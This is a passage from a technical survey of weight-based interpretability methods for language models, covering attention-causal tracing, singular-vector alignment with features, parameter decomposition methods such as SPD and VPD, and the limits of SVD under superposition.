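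Subtracting a traced signal from the residual stream usually made GPT-2 worse at choosing the right name, and adding a second copy made it better. These edits were tiny. When Franco and Crovella edited only the input to the later head, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors was generally above 0.999. The traces covered attention heads but not MLPs.

Franco and Crovella (2025) defined the search causally in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. Each time a head attends to a token, they look for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components had not written to that subspace. They also report "a surprising degree of global coordination across attention heads".

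*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) uses a refinement called ACC++, which treats each component's output along each singular vector as a separate candidate. The method ranks the candidates by estimated effect on the attention weight, accounting for the softmax, and removes them one by one until the weight drops below a threshold. On IOI prompts in Gemma-2 2B, this reduced the average circuit from 688 nodes to 87, and most of the remaining signals used a single singular vector. The researchers also found that one model can solve the task with different signals depending on the prompt. When they translated the task into other languages, the same components were often involved, but the signals between them were language-specific. A list of heads would not show this difference.

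ACC++ also handles rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. Because of this rotation, no single QK matrix gives a head's scores at all positions. ACC++ applies the rotation to the token vectors instead, so one matrix is enough.

ACC++ signals are easier to describe than one would expect from Millidge and Black's token lists. The same researchers had language models write and check a description of each signal, as others had done for SAE entries. A statistical test assessed whether each description fitted texts on which the signal was strong better than it fitted random texts. It did for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Even a vague description can pass this test, and the largest model had the lowest pass rate.

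### Learned masks

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, asked how many singular directions a task needs across the whole of GPT-2 small. They decomposed the QK and OV matrices of every head and both matrices of every MLP, and gave each singular direction a mask value between 0 and 1. They then trained only the masks, using the loss

KL(original model ‖ masked model) + λ(m₁ + m₂ + …).

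The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the masked model's next-token probabilities are from the original's, and is zero when the two match. The other term pushes mask values towards zero, so that only useful directions keep a high value.

On IOI, the masks kept about 9% of the directions, with a KL divergence of 0.21. The masked model's prediction matched the original's 77% of the time, and its accuracy was 70%, compared with 79% for the full model. On a gender pronoun task, the masks kept about 3% of directions and the predictions matched 86% of the time. The masked model did much worse on a task that involves continuing with a larger number, matching the original only 33% of the time with about 5% of directions kept. Exact matching is a harsh test for that task because many numbers are acceptable, but it is still hard to agree with the paper's claim that pruning had "minimal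 impact".

The 9% is also not enough to run the model. In the OV and MLP matrices, the masked directions still carried activations from a similar prompt with a different answer. The masks therefore selected the directions that distinguish the two prompts, while the masked directions could supply everything the prompts had in common. The researchers removed the masked directions outright only in the QK matrices. However, the learned selection had a much lower KL divergence than a selection of random directions or of those with the largest singular values.

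Ahmad and colleagues then examined head 9.6, one of the mover heads. One of its directions responds very strongly to the first token of any text. Another separates names from actions, with average readings of +3.5 for names and −4.4 for words such as "went" and "gave". A third also responds to names, often more strongly at their first mention. They interpret these as separate functions within one head. But two perpendicular directions both respond to names, so each direction need not correspond to one feature. They acknowledge having no formal justification for assuming that singular directions match the model's own subroutines.

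### A toy model with an attention head

The SVD is a purely algebraic operation, so it isn't obvious why its vectors should relate to features. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) address this question in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, using a small model whose features they can observe directly.

The researchers added one attention head to the toy model of superposition, which has feature directions w₀, w₁ and so on. The head compares a query token r with several other tokens, and the researchers chose which pairs of features should attract attention. For example, the head might have to attend to another token s to the extent that w₀ is present in r and w₁ in s. The loss combines the reconstruction error with the difference between the head's attention and the target, so the model learns the features and the QK matrix together.

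With 20 features in ten dimensions and no attention head, the features settled into ten pairs of opposite directions. When an attention head was included and had to respond to w₀ and w₁, its QK matrix developed one large singular value, whose left singular vector aligned with w₀ and right singular vector with w₁. In a larger run with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to respond to 20 pairs of features with different strengths. All 40 features in those pairs aligned with singular vectors, starting with the strongest pairs, and the singular values reflected the strengths.

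The result held across several random seeds, numbers of features and head sizes. It failed when each feature appeared in fewer than about 4% of inputs. Franco and colleagues attribute this to the pairs occurring too rarely for the model to learn them. Longer training might fix this, but many features in real text appear in far fewer than 4% of inputs.

### Why alignment occurs

The paper's first theorem holds the features fixed and considers a head that should respond to a single pair, x₁ in the query token and y₁ in the attended one. Let x₁, x₂, … be all the features that can occur in the query, and define

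Σ_X = x₁x₁ᵀ + x₂x₂ᵀ + …,

with Σ_Y defined in the same way for the attended tokens. Each feature occurs at random and independently of the others. If training reaches the lowest possible loss, the QK matrix is

W_QK = α(Σ_X⁻¹x₁)(Σ_Y⁻¹y₁)ᵀ

for some positive number α. This matrix has rank one. Its left singular vector is proportional to Σ_X⁻¹x₁ and its right singular vector to Σ_Y⁻¹y₁, so both are "whitened" versions of the features, corrected for how the other features are spread.

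The proof begins with the choice of target. Ideally, the score would be 1 for the pair (x₁, y₁) and 0 for every other pair of features, but in general no matrix can achieve this when there are more features than dimensions. The theorem therefore uses the matrix above as the target, which is the best least-squares approximation to the ideal. It remains to show that training recovers it. The loss is lowest when the head's attention equals the target attention on every input. Since adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the softmax, the scores themselves only have to agree up to a constant. If D is the difference between the head's matrix and the target, then

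rᵀD(s_j − s₁) = 0

for every query r and every pair of attended tokens s_j and s₁. But random combinations of features produce queries and differences in every direction of the space, and only D = 0 gives zero for all of them. So the head's matrix must equal the target. This means the rank of one is built into the target, and the theorem doesn't show that training favours simple matrices in general. Its useful content is the formula for the directions.

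The three overlapping features from the section on sparse autoencoders show what whitening does. "Law" is (1, 0), "question" is (0, 1) and "French" is (0.6, 0.8), so Σ_X has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 1.64). For a head that detects "law", the formula gives a singular vector proportional to (0.82, −0.24), which has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with "law" and tilts away from "French". Along this vector, a unit of "French" produces 37% of the reading that a unit of "law" does, compared with 60% along the "law" direction itself. But "question" now produces a small negative reading instead of none. An SAE's encoder directions can differ from its decoder directions for much the same reason.

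If the features are spread equally in all directions, Σ_X is a multiple of the identity matrix and whitening changes nothing. The singular vectors then point exactly along x₁ and y₁.

Singular vectors are harder to align with several features at once, because they are perpendicular and features in superposition generally are not. In the toy model, the features the head responds to became perpendicular to the rest, which had to share the remaining dimensions. Franco and colleagues attribute this to the reconstruction loss, which penalises overlap between features. A further theorem covers a simple case with two pairs, where the first already matches the singular vectors and the second can move. If the second pair can reach the lowest attention loss without overlapping the first, the arrangement with the lowest total loss has no overlap.

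That mechanism depends on spare dimensions. In the run with 40 features of interest, the other 60 were left with about ten dimensions. GPT-2 small has 144 heads sharing 768 dimensions, so they can't all have dozens of perpendicular directions unless many heads use the same features. Franco and colleagues studied one head and don't say how several would divide the space.

### Unevenly spread features

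Another theorem limits how far the singular vectors can stray from the features when the spread is slightly uneven. It measures unevenness by the largest stretching factor of a matrix E_X, where N is the number of features, D the number of dimensions, and

Σ_X = (N/D)(I + E_X).

If the query and attended features are equally uneven, the bound restricts the angle only when this measure is below about 0.11. Franco and colleagues estimated the measure for GPT-2 small, using SAE dictionary directions in place of the features, and got values between 10 and 55 depending on the layer. These values are too large for the theorem to restrict the angle in GPT-2 small.

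They instead ran an experiment in which they froze 20 features in ten dimensions, stretched them along a random direction by amounts that covered most of GPT-2's range, and trained only the head. Even near the largest stretch, the mean cosine similarity between a feature and its best-matching singular vector stayed above 0.75, which they describe as good alignment.

An alignment of 0.75 is better than chance, but not by a wide margin. Ten perpendicular vectors in a ten-dimensional space always include one fairly close to any given direction, and for a random direction the best match averages about 0.61. Stretching along one direction may also poorly imitate how GPT-2's features cluster. The alignment improved considerably when the researchers multiplied the singular vectors by Σ_X to undo the whitening, as the first theorem predicts. But doing this in a real model requires already knowing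 how its features are distributed.

### Sparse scores in trained models

Researchers can test one prediction of alignment without knowing the features. If each singular vector matches one feature, and a pair of tokens contains only a few features the head responds to, then only a few terms of the score should be large. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so Franco and colleagues tested this on relative attention, which is a token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. Relative attention splits into the same kind of terms, with s replaced by its difference from the average over the other tokens.

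The measure of sparsity was the square of the terms' average size, divided by the average of their squares. It is 1 if all n terms have the same size and 1/n if only one is nonzero. In the toy model, the terms became sparser by this measure during training when the tokens contained a relevant pair of features, and stayed spread out otherwise.

They then ran Pythia-160M, which has saved copies from many stages of training, on one IOI prompt. Averaged over 12 heads from a known circuit, the terms became sparser in a similar way as training progressed. By the end, one to four singular vectors were typically enough to reconstruct the relative attention. This count has the weakness described above, since a few of 64 random terms can often do the same. The terms were also much less sparse in some heads than in others.

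Stronger evidence comes from a control experiment in which Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values. The sparsity measure no longer fell, so the sparsity isn't just a result of a few large singular values. In some heads, the largest terms came from some of the smallest singular values. In trained GPT-2, on 128 IOI prompts with varied names and templates, most heads again needed only a few singular vectors.

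These results fit the alignment hypothesis but don't establish it, because nobody directly observed the features in Pythia or GPT-2. Sparse scores could also arise if singular vectors match bundles of features that often occur together. Franco and Crovella pointed out in 2024 that, among rank-one matrices of a fixed size, the one that scores vectors x and y highest is proportional to xyᵀ. A head trained to attend from one kind of token to another might therefore build a term out of typical token vectors, each of which may contain several features. The head's score would be just as sparse, and a random rotation would destroy the sparsity in the same way. Franco and colleagues raise the related possibility that some singular vectors follow directions overrepresented among the features. They reply that earlier studies found many singular vectors interpretable, which suggests that this doesn't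 happen to all of them.

Most of the theory and experiments also assume that a head responds to fewer feature pairs than it has dimensions. In a preliminary test, Franco and colleagues gave a five-dimensional head up to ten pairs. The strongest pairs still each had their own singular vector, but the weakest all shared the one with the smallest singular value, so the head could confuse them. It is unknown how many feature pairs a real 64-dimensional head responds to, and therefore how many of its singular vectors they would share.

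## Weight components learned from data

Singular vectors follow from the weights by a fixed rule, and polytopes follow from the neurons' thresholds. Neither rule accounts for which parts of the weights the network needs for a given input. Supporters of parameter decomposition agree with Millidge and Black that the weights are the right object to decompose, but they want to learn the components from data. They train the components so that all of them together add up to the network's weights, but the network needs only a few for any one input.

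### Features of the data and features of the model

Chughtai and Bushnaq explain the motivation in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post they wrote at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They criticise any method that decomposes one layer's activations in isolation, including SAEs and principal component analysis. Such methods look for patterns that summarise the activations, but the network may compute with different features.

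Suppose a model receives two numbers, x and y, and treats them as independent, but every pair (x, y) in the data lies on one complicated curve. Anyone who studies the activations will find the curve and may think it important, although the model doesn't use it. The random transformers that Heap and colleagues tested are a similar real case, since they can pass on sparse structure from the text without having learned anything.

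In another example, a model stores red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four entries can describe each object with one active entry ("red square") instead of two ("red" and "square"), so the sparsity penalty favours the combinations. Chughtai and Bushnaq concede that the penalty can also favour separate features. With three colours and three shapes active at once, the pairs would take nine entries and the separate features only six. But the network doesn't have to use the sparser description.

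The post's most technical example is an MLP that approximates x² with ten ReLU neurons. Its output is a single weighted sum of their activations, so only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space affects the output. The activations also vary along other directions, and nothing leads an SAE to pick out the one that affects the output. A researcher could read this direction off W_out here, but that would be much harder in a layer whose 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions, each using ten neurons, many of them shared with other functions. One reader pointed out that the gradient of the output with respect to the activations also reveals the direction. It does, but a gradient contains information about the rest of the network, which is what Chughtai and Bushnaq want methods to use.

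Other readers defended the use of activations. One suggested testing each feature by steering with it or removing it, and checking whether the output changes as expected. The reply was that a direction only close to the model's own would often pass this test, and that nobody knows in advance what the ideal change looks like. Another reader thought it hardly matters whether an SAE finds "red" or "red square", because the effects of "red square" and "red circle" on later layers together give the effect of "red". Chughtai and Bushnaq answered that the same defence would work for neurons. Neurons describe a layer without any error, and every feature is some combination of them, so the whole task is to work out the right combinations from later computations. The reader still thought SAE entries were more valuable, to the extent that people can understand them.

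Another objection to methods that use only weights is that the same weights could belong to a safe classifier or a dangerous one, depending on what the inputs represent, so a safety assessment also needs data. This objection applies less to parameter decomposition than to vocabulary projection, because parameter decomposition uses data to choose its components. Chughtai and Bushnaq accept that they have no conclusive argument. Their examples show that activations can mislead, but not how often this happens in trained language models.

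### Components that sum to the weights

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all of a network's weights as one long vector and look for components that are vectors of the same length. In their example, many neurons in several layers may together store the fact that the sky is blue, but a single vector in the space of weights could still implement it. Removing that vector should change the output only when the network uses the fact.

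The learned components must sum to the network's weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on each input, and each component should be simple, meaning it has low rank and spans few layers.

An SVD meets the first condition exactly but can fail the second. Suppose a matrix W, with rows (1, 0, 0.6) and (0, 1, 0.8), turns amounts of "law", "question" and "French" into the two-dimensional activations used earlier. Its SVD has two parts, with singular values √2 and 1.

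| Feature present | Output of W | From part 1 | From part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| law | (1, 0) | (0.36, 0.48) | (0.64, −0.48) |
| question | (0, 1) | (0.48, 0.64) | (−0.48, 0.36) |
| French | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0) |

"Law" and "question" each need both parts, and so the whole matrix. We could instead split W into its three columns. These are also rank-one matrices that add up to W, but each feature needs only its own column. The SVD can't return these three parts because it never has more parts than the rank of the matrix.

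Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), searches for such components by training. For each batch of inputs, it takes these steps:

1. Run the original network and use gradients to estimate how much the output depends on each component.
2. Keep the components with the highest estimates, add them together, and run the network with only those weights.
3. Adjust the components to reduce three losses. One measures the difference between their sum and the original weights, another the difference between the two outputs. The last penalises the singular values of the active components, raised to a power below one, which pushes the smaller ones towards zero and so lowers the rank.

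Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy models for which they thought they knew the right components. In the toy model of superposition, these are the columns of W. With 5 features in two dimensions and 40 features in ten, the learned components pointed in almost exactly the same directions as the columns, with average cosine similarities of 0.998 and 0.996, but were about 11% and 6% too short. In a harder test, a network with 50 neurons had to compute xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for 100 separate inputs. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions, even though every function was spread over several neurons. When the researchers removed half of the components but kept those for the active inputs, the error usually rose only a little. However, some components also included part of a second function, and this happened more often when the 50 neurons were split between two layers.

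APD is impractical for real models. Each component takes as much memory as the network, and the researcher has to guess how many components to use for an input. APD gave the right answer only within a narrow range of settings.

### Testing components by random partial removal

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed both problems. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents,

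W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …,

where V is the direction a piece reads and U the direction it writes, as in an SVD. The directions need not be perpendicular, and there can be more pieces than the rank of the matrix. Pieces that the network always uses together can later be grouped into a larger component.

Instead of estimating importance from gradients, SPD learns to predict it. For each subcomponent, a very small network looks at how strongly the current input activates V and outputs an importance g between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number

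m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is drawn evenly from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays fully on, while one with g = 0 can end up anywhere between off and fully on. At g = 0.95, SPD removes at most 5% of it. The network's output should stay the same whatever the random numbers are.

In the earlier example, an input with only "law" multiplies the columns for "question" and "French" by zero, so we can scale those columns down by any amount and still get (1, 0). But if we halve part 2 of the SVD, the output becomes (0.68, 0.24). The total importance needed on this input is therefore 1 for the columns and 2 for the singular parts.

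Randomly removing parts of the unimportant components is a stricter test than switching them all off. Suppose one component adds 3 to a token's score and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both could pass as unimportant under the weaker test, but removing part of only one would change the score. The stricter test also rules out a lookup table, in which each training text has its own component that reproduces the network's output on that text, and a leftover component makes all the components sum to the network's weights. Each text would need only one component, but under random removal many of the other texts' components would stay partly on and distort the output.

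The full loss has four terms:

L = ‖W − (U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …)‖² + β₁D_all + β₂D_layer + β₃(g₁ᵖ + g₂ᵖ + …)

The first term keeps the sum of the components close to the original weights, averaged over all the matrices. D_all measures how much the output changes when SPD masks every layer. D_layer measures the same change when SPD masks one layer at a time, which gives a less noisy signal. Without the last term, SPD could predict an importance of 1 for every component and remove none.

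On the toy model of superposition, SPD matched the directions of the columns to three decimal places and their lengths to within about 1%. Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, in the middle of the model with five features and two dimensions. A dictionary method could describe such a linear map with more and more specialised entries. SPD used five subcomponents for the features and two for the identity matrix, the fewest rank-one matrices that can add up to it, and left the rest of the 20 available unused. APD failed on this model.

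SPD and APD gave different results for the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. Both split W_in into 100 pieces, one for each function. APD also split W_out into about 100 pieces, while SPD found 50 that were nearly always important together, which makes W_out a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong because of a badly chosen setting, and SPD's decomposition reproduces the network more cleanly. But they say they were originally unsure what the right answer for W_out was. When they set the importance penalty too high, SPD also split W_out into roughly one piece per function, with a worse reconstruction. The results for networks with two or three layers also varied with the random starting point. SPD is much less sensitive to its settings than APD, but a researcher still has to choose them, and in a real network there is no known answer to check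 against.

### Decomposing a small language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., April 2026) decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The new version of the method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), keeps the random masks and adds masks that an optimiser chooses to do as much damage as possible. The optimiser can mask a subcomponent only to the extent that VPD has marked it as unimportant. The function that predicts importance is now a transformer that takes the activations of all layers as input.

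VPD also penalises subcomponents that matter too often, because a single rank-one matrix can do two unrelated jobs, one when the input lies along V and another when it points the opposite way. Millidge and Black's vector with "fire" at one end and "ice" at the other had the same form. If a subcomponent matters fully on N tokens, the penalty is proportional to N log₂(1 + N). This expression is 25.4 for one subcomponent used on eight tokens but totals 18.6 for two used on four tokens each, so separating the two jobs lowers the penalty.

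VPD could use up to 38,912 subcomponents for the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices. It used about 10,000, of which an average of 205 were important at any one token. Bushnaq and colleagues then varied the number available from half to four times the original number. The number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, so VPD didn't split its components more finely when more were available.

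They ran the model with different sets of these subcomponents switched on to see how much of the model they capture. They also compared each loss with the original model's training curve to find when in training the original had the same loss.

| Weights in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones reduced at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
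| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With only the important subcomponents active, the model predicts text about as well as it did 12% of the way through training, though the text it generates still looks similar in most cases. Turning all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents back on lowers the loss from 2.94 to 2.72, so together they help the model predict text.

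The adversarial test gave worse results. After 20 optimisation steps, the chosen masks produced a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original model's predictions. This rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320, so some combinations of "unimportant" subcomponents can change the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness but don't think it should be complete, because an optimiser can always add up tiny amounts of interference from circuits that are otherwise idle. They don't know how much robustness is enough. Robustness matters because they hope to combine explanations of single texts into an explanation of the whole model, which works only if the parts needed for one text don't disturb the model's computation on another.

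Many of the subcomponents have a clear role. In one attention layer, a query subcomponent is active on forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and a key subcomponent is active on the word "it". Together they detect phrases such as "it is". SVD studies of attention usually analyze one head at a time, but VPD's subcomponents can span all the heads in a layer, and most do. The largest query subcomponent and the largest key subcomponent in this layer matter on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. They interact strongly when the two tokens are close together, and weakly or negatively when they are far apart. This pattern appears in several heads, so attention to recent tokens isn't limited to the one head that a researcher would label a "previous token head".

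Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They found an MLP subcomponent that is important when the model predicts emoticons, and added the unembedding vector for "o" to its output direction. This made the model more likely to complete a colon as ":o". They also trained small weight updates called LoRA adapters to produce the same behavior. An adapter trained on ten examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit on nearby tokens but more elsewhere, and one trained on 947 examples had fewer in both places. Although the researchers had picked a task that suited their method, ten examples were enough for ordinary training to compete with an edit that depended on decomposing the entire model. They call the result preliminary.

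VPD also leaves the nonlinear part of the computation mostly unexplained. Its graphs show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a given text, but a graph alone is not enough to compute the model's output.

The main obstacle to decomposing larger models is compute. Vigouroux and Sharkey write in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* that scaling the full method "requires vast compute", so they decompose only what the model uses on chosen inputs and let one large component handle everything else. This let them extract a part of a four-block model that deals only with CSS, the language for styling web pages. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) proposes another scalable version, which ties weight components to activation space.

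*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) decomposes models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, which is about 400 times larger than the model VPD decomposed. It rewrites each matrix as a set of intermediate units, each with only a few connections on either side. One variant of the method needs no data. The study includes exact SVDs and random factorisations as controls, to separate the benefit of sparse connections from the benefit of factoring a matrix.

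### MLPs without thresholds

Another option is to change the network so that its weights are easier to read. Pearce and colleagues took this route in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, published at the ICLR conference in 2025. A bilinear MLP has no activation function. Each neuron instead computes two weighted sums of the input and multiplies them together, so any output of the layer has the form

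y = u₁(w₁·x)(v₁·x) + u₂(w₂·x)(v₂·x) + …

Multiplying this out gives only squares and products of pairs of inputs. We can therefore write it as y = xᵀBx, where B is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the weights. The eigenvectors e₁, e₂, … of B are perpendicular, and with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … the output becomes

y = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

Suppose the input has two numbers, one neuron computes x₁(x₁ + 4x₂), the other computes x₂·x₂, and the output adds them. Then

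y = x₁² + 4x₁x₂ + x₂²,

so B has rows (1, 2) and (2, 1). Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 3, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −1. In these terms,

y = 1.5(x₁ + x₂)² − 0.5(x₁ − x₂)².

The output is high when the two inputs agree and low when they are opposed. For example, (1, 1) gives 6 and (1, −1) gives −2. The eigenvectors show this pattern, which neither neuron shows on its own, and we found them without running the network on any data. The same formula holds for every input, so there are no polytopes to track.

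Pearce and colleagues found interpretable eigenvectors in image classifiers and used the weights to identify circuits in small language models. Each eigenvector belongs to one output direction, so a researcher first has to decide which outputs to explain. The eigenvectors for an output are also perpendicular to one another, so they may mix overlapping features, as singular vectors do. The bigger practical limit is that the exact calculation doesn't work with activation functions such as GELU, which most language models use.

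### Transformers with sparse weights

Developers can also train a transformer so that most of its weights are exactly zero, which leaves each neuron with few connections. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, presented at ICML 2026, tests whether a person could then understand the remaining weights individually. Earlier studies of circuits had mostly explained what a component does in one task, but the same component can do something else on other text, so this test covers the whole training distribution. A language model writes a short account of when a given weight matters, and the pipeline checks the account on held-out text. Between 17% and 35% of the nonzero weights passed in two sparse transformers, compared with 5–9% in two ordinary ones. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the remaining weights still have no verified account, and even a verified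 account doesn't explain what the network computes with the weight. To use either sparse weights or bilinear MLPs on an existing model, its developer would have to at least partly retrain it, and would then be explaining a somewhat different model.

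## Can orthogonal singular vectors recover overlapping features?

The directions in a singular value decomposition (SVD), unlike components learned from data, can't overlap or outnumber the rank of the matrix. If a matrix handles many features in superposition, its singular vectors must miss some of them or mix them together.

### Three features in a plane

Take three features, A, B and C, in a two-dimensional activation space, with unit directions 120° apart:

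a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87).

Suppose a layer writes these features, so its weight matrix W has the three directions as columns. The output directions of its SVD are the eigenvectors of

WWᵀ = aaᵀ + bbᵀ + ccᵀ = 1.5 I,

where I is the identity matrix. Both singular values are therefore √1.5 ≈ 1.22. Since I stretches every direction equally, any two perpendicular unit vectors in the plane are valid output directions. A computer will still print one pair, but the choice has nothing to do with the features.

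Doubling the strength of A changes its column to (2, 0). WWᵀ then has 4.5 and 1.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the singular values are √4.5 ≈ 2.12 and √1.5 ≈ 1.22. The top output direction is (1, 0), which is the direction of A. The other must be (0, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with B and −0.87 with C. A vocabulary projection might show B's tokens at one end and C's at the other. A researcher could mistake B and C for opposites, although they are only 120° apart and neither lies along the vector.

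The SVD finds A exactly only because B and C are equally strong and balance each other. If A, B and C have strengths of 2, 1.5 and 1, the top vector lies 12° away from A. The second vector lies 18° from the line through C and 42° from the line through B, even though B is stronger than C. When the strengths are nearly equal, the top vector is A if A is 1% stronger than the other two, but changes to B if B is 1% stronger instead.

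In this example, we can read the features off the columns of W because each input number is the amount of one feature. A matrix that reads from the residual stream does not have inputs labelled this way.

### What sparsity adds

Sparse coding, the general technique behind sparse autoencoders (SAEs), can recover all three features from the activations if the features rarely occur together. Suppose each feature is present in 10% of inputs, independently of the others, in varying positive amounts. Then about 90% of the activations that contain any feature contain only one, so most of these activations lie on three rays from the origin. A dictionary of a, b and c describes each of these single-feature activations with one active entry. Any other three directions would need two entries for some of those activations, so a sparsity penalty favours the true features.

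Principal component analysis of the same activations would fail. If the amounts of the three features vary equally, the covariance matrix of the activations is also a multiple of I, so it has no preferred directions. The features are identifiable because they tend to occur alone, and neither the covariance matrix nor WWᵀ contains this information.

Sparse coding has a limit too, because a + b + c = 0 means that adding the same amount of all three features leaves the activation unchanged. For example, the amounts (1, 1, 0) and (1.5, 1.5, 0.5) both produce (0.5, 0.87). Sparse coding gives the solution that contains a zero, which is correct unless all three features are present. All three are present in only one input in 1,000 here. If they usually occurred together, sparse coding would often get the amounts wrong, and the data would no longer show three clear rays.

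### Objections to Millidge and Black

Readers of Millidge and Black's post raised both problems. One pointed out that singular vectors are unstable when their singular values are nearly equal. In the post's plot for one OV matrix, nearly all the values seemed to be either about 10 or about 0, so only the span of the vectors would be well defined.

Millidge and Black replied that the plot was misleading. An OV matrix in GPT-2 medium has rank 64, and the drop after the 64th singular value had made the differences among the first 64 hard to see. Replotted without the drop, the values fell roughly exponentially to about 0.6, and none seemed close enough to its neighbours to cause problems. Other heads had similar spectra.

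As far as the plot shows, this answers the objection. But if the singular values start near 10, neighbouring values differ by only about 4–5% on average, and the absolute gaps shrink further down the list. The lower vectors are therefore the most likely to change if the weights change slightly, for example after a little more training. Millidge and Black didn't test this.

Another reader objected that an SVD can never recover a dense packing of nearly perpendicular features, and suggested sparse coding instead. Millidge and Black agreed about the limit and said they were already exploring sparse coding. But they argued that nobody knows how densely networks pack their features, so an SVD might still find a reasonable fraction of them. They added that if related features lie close together in a network, a singular vector might be a useful average of them.

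Singular vectors have to be perpendicular only within a single matrix, so vectors from different attention heads can overlap. GPT-2 medium has 384 heads, whose OV matrices together have up to 24,576 output directions in a residual stream of 1,024 dimensions. This combined list can contain overlapping features as long as different heads write them. Training may also make the features that one head uses perpendicular, as in the toy model with an attention head. The problem remains for features that overlap within one matrix, and it is probably worst in MLPs, which have one large input matrix and one large output matrix instead of many small heads.

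The averaging argument works for features that are close together. For two equally strong features 20° apart, the top singular vector lies halfway between them and has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with each. The second vector distinguishes them, but its singular value is only 0.25, compared with 1.39 for the top one. A researcher who reads only the top vectors would therefore see the general subject but miss the difference between the two features. Averaging doesn't help in the 120° example, because B and C point in opposite directions along the second vector.

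Millidge and Black also replied that they had decomposed weights, not activations, and didn't necessarily expect a weight matrix to pack its directions densely. They admitted that their method couldn't rule out the network doing its real processing along combinations of several singular vectors.

### Small singular values

*Small Singular Values Matter* tests how much of each weight matrix differs from random numbers. If the entries of a large n × m matrix (n ≥ m) are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s, its singular values follow the Marchenko–Pastur law and lie between

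s√n(1 − √(m/n)) and s√n(1 + √(m/n)).

For an MLP matrix four times as long as it is wide, these bounds are 0.5 and 1.5 times s√n. Weights are random before training, so the study treats singular values outside the bounds as signs of learning. A square matrix has a lower bound of zero, so only its large singular values can fall outside the bounds.

Query matrices in BERT, Pythia and Llama had many unusually large singular values, while the singular values of attention-output matrices were close to the prediction for random matrices. The MLP matrices the researchers examined in BERT and Pythia had singular values both above and below the range predicted for random matrices.

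They then compared the input-side singular vectors with the principal components of the activations entering each matrix. In one BERT MLP matrix, the vectors with the largest and smallest singular values had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with some principal component, while a random vector in this 768-dimensional space would reach only about 0.12. The similarity fell sharply for vectors with intermediate singular values. In Pythia, vectors with large singular values began to align within the first 1,000 training steps, but those with the smallest values began to align only late in training.

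This shows that training adapts both ends of the spectrum to the data, but it doesn't show that the singular vectors are features. Principal components are also perpendicular, so they can mix overlapping features in the same way.

To see which singular values matter, the researchers sorted each matrix's values into tenths by size. They deleted one tenth at a time from all of Pythia's matrices of a given type and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Deleting the largest tenth always made predictions much worse. In the MLP matrices, deleting the smallest tenth hurt predictions more than deleting some of the middle tenths. A small singular value can matter if the activations have a large component along its input vector, and the alignment with principal components suggests that they do.

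This is a problem for methods that use only the vectors with the largest singular values. In a model as wide as GPT-2 medium, the tenth with the smallest singular values starts around the 920th vector, and Millidge and Black labelled only the top 40 per matrix by hand.

The study also fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning made no clear difference to the final accuracy, but deleting it afterwards reduced accuracy sharply. The final version of *Small Singular Values Matter* reports that the smallest tenth can be the third most influential of the ten groups after fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning refines a model mainly through these small values. But fine-tuning could repair the damage when the deletion came first, so the comparison doesn't prove that the small values mattered less before fine-tuning.

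*Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) decomposes the change in a model's weights during fine-tuning instead of the weights themselves. Deleting the smaller parts of that change made three language models rely less on misleading shortcuts in the training data and lowered their accuracy by less than two percentage points. The smaller parts of an update can therefore encode a recognisable behaviour.

A matrix can still be important if its spectrum looks random. An appendix to the random-matrix study describes an image classifier trained so that its weights stayed close to their random starting values. Removing the smallest fifth of the singular values significantly reduced this classifier's accuracy, but made almost no difference to a normally trained one.

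### Different seeds, different dictionaries

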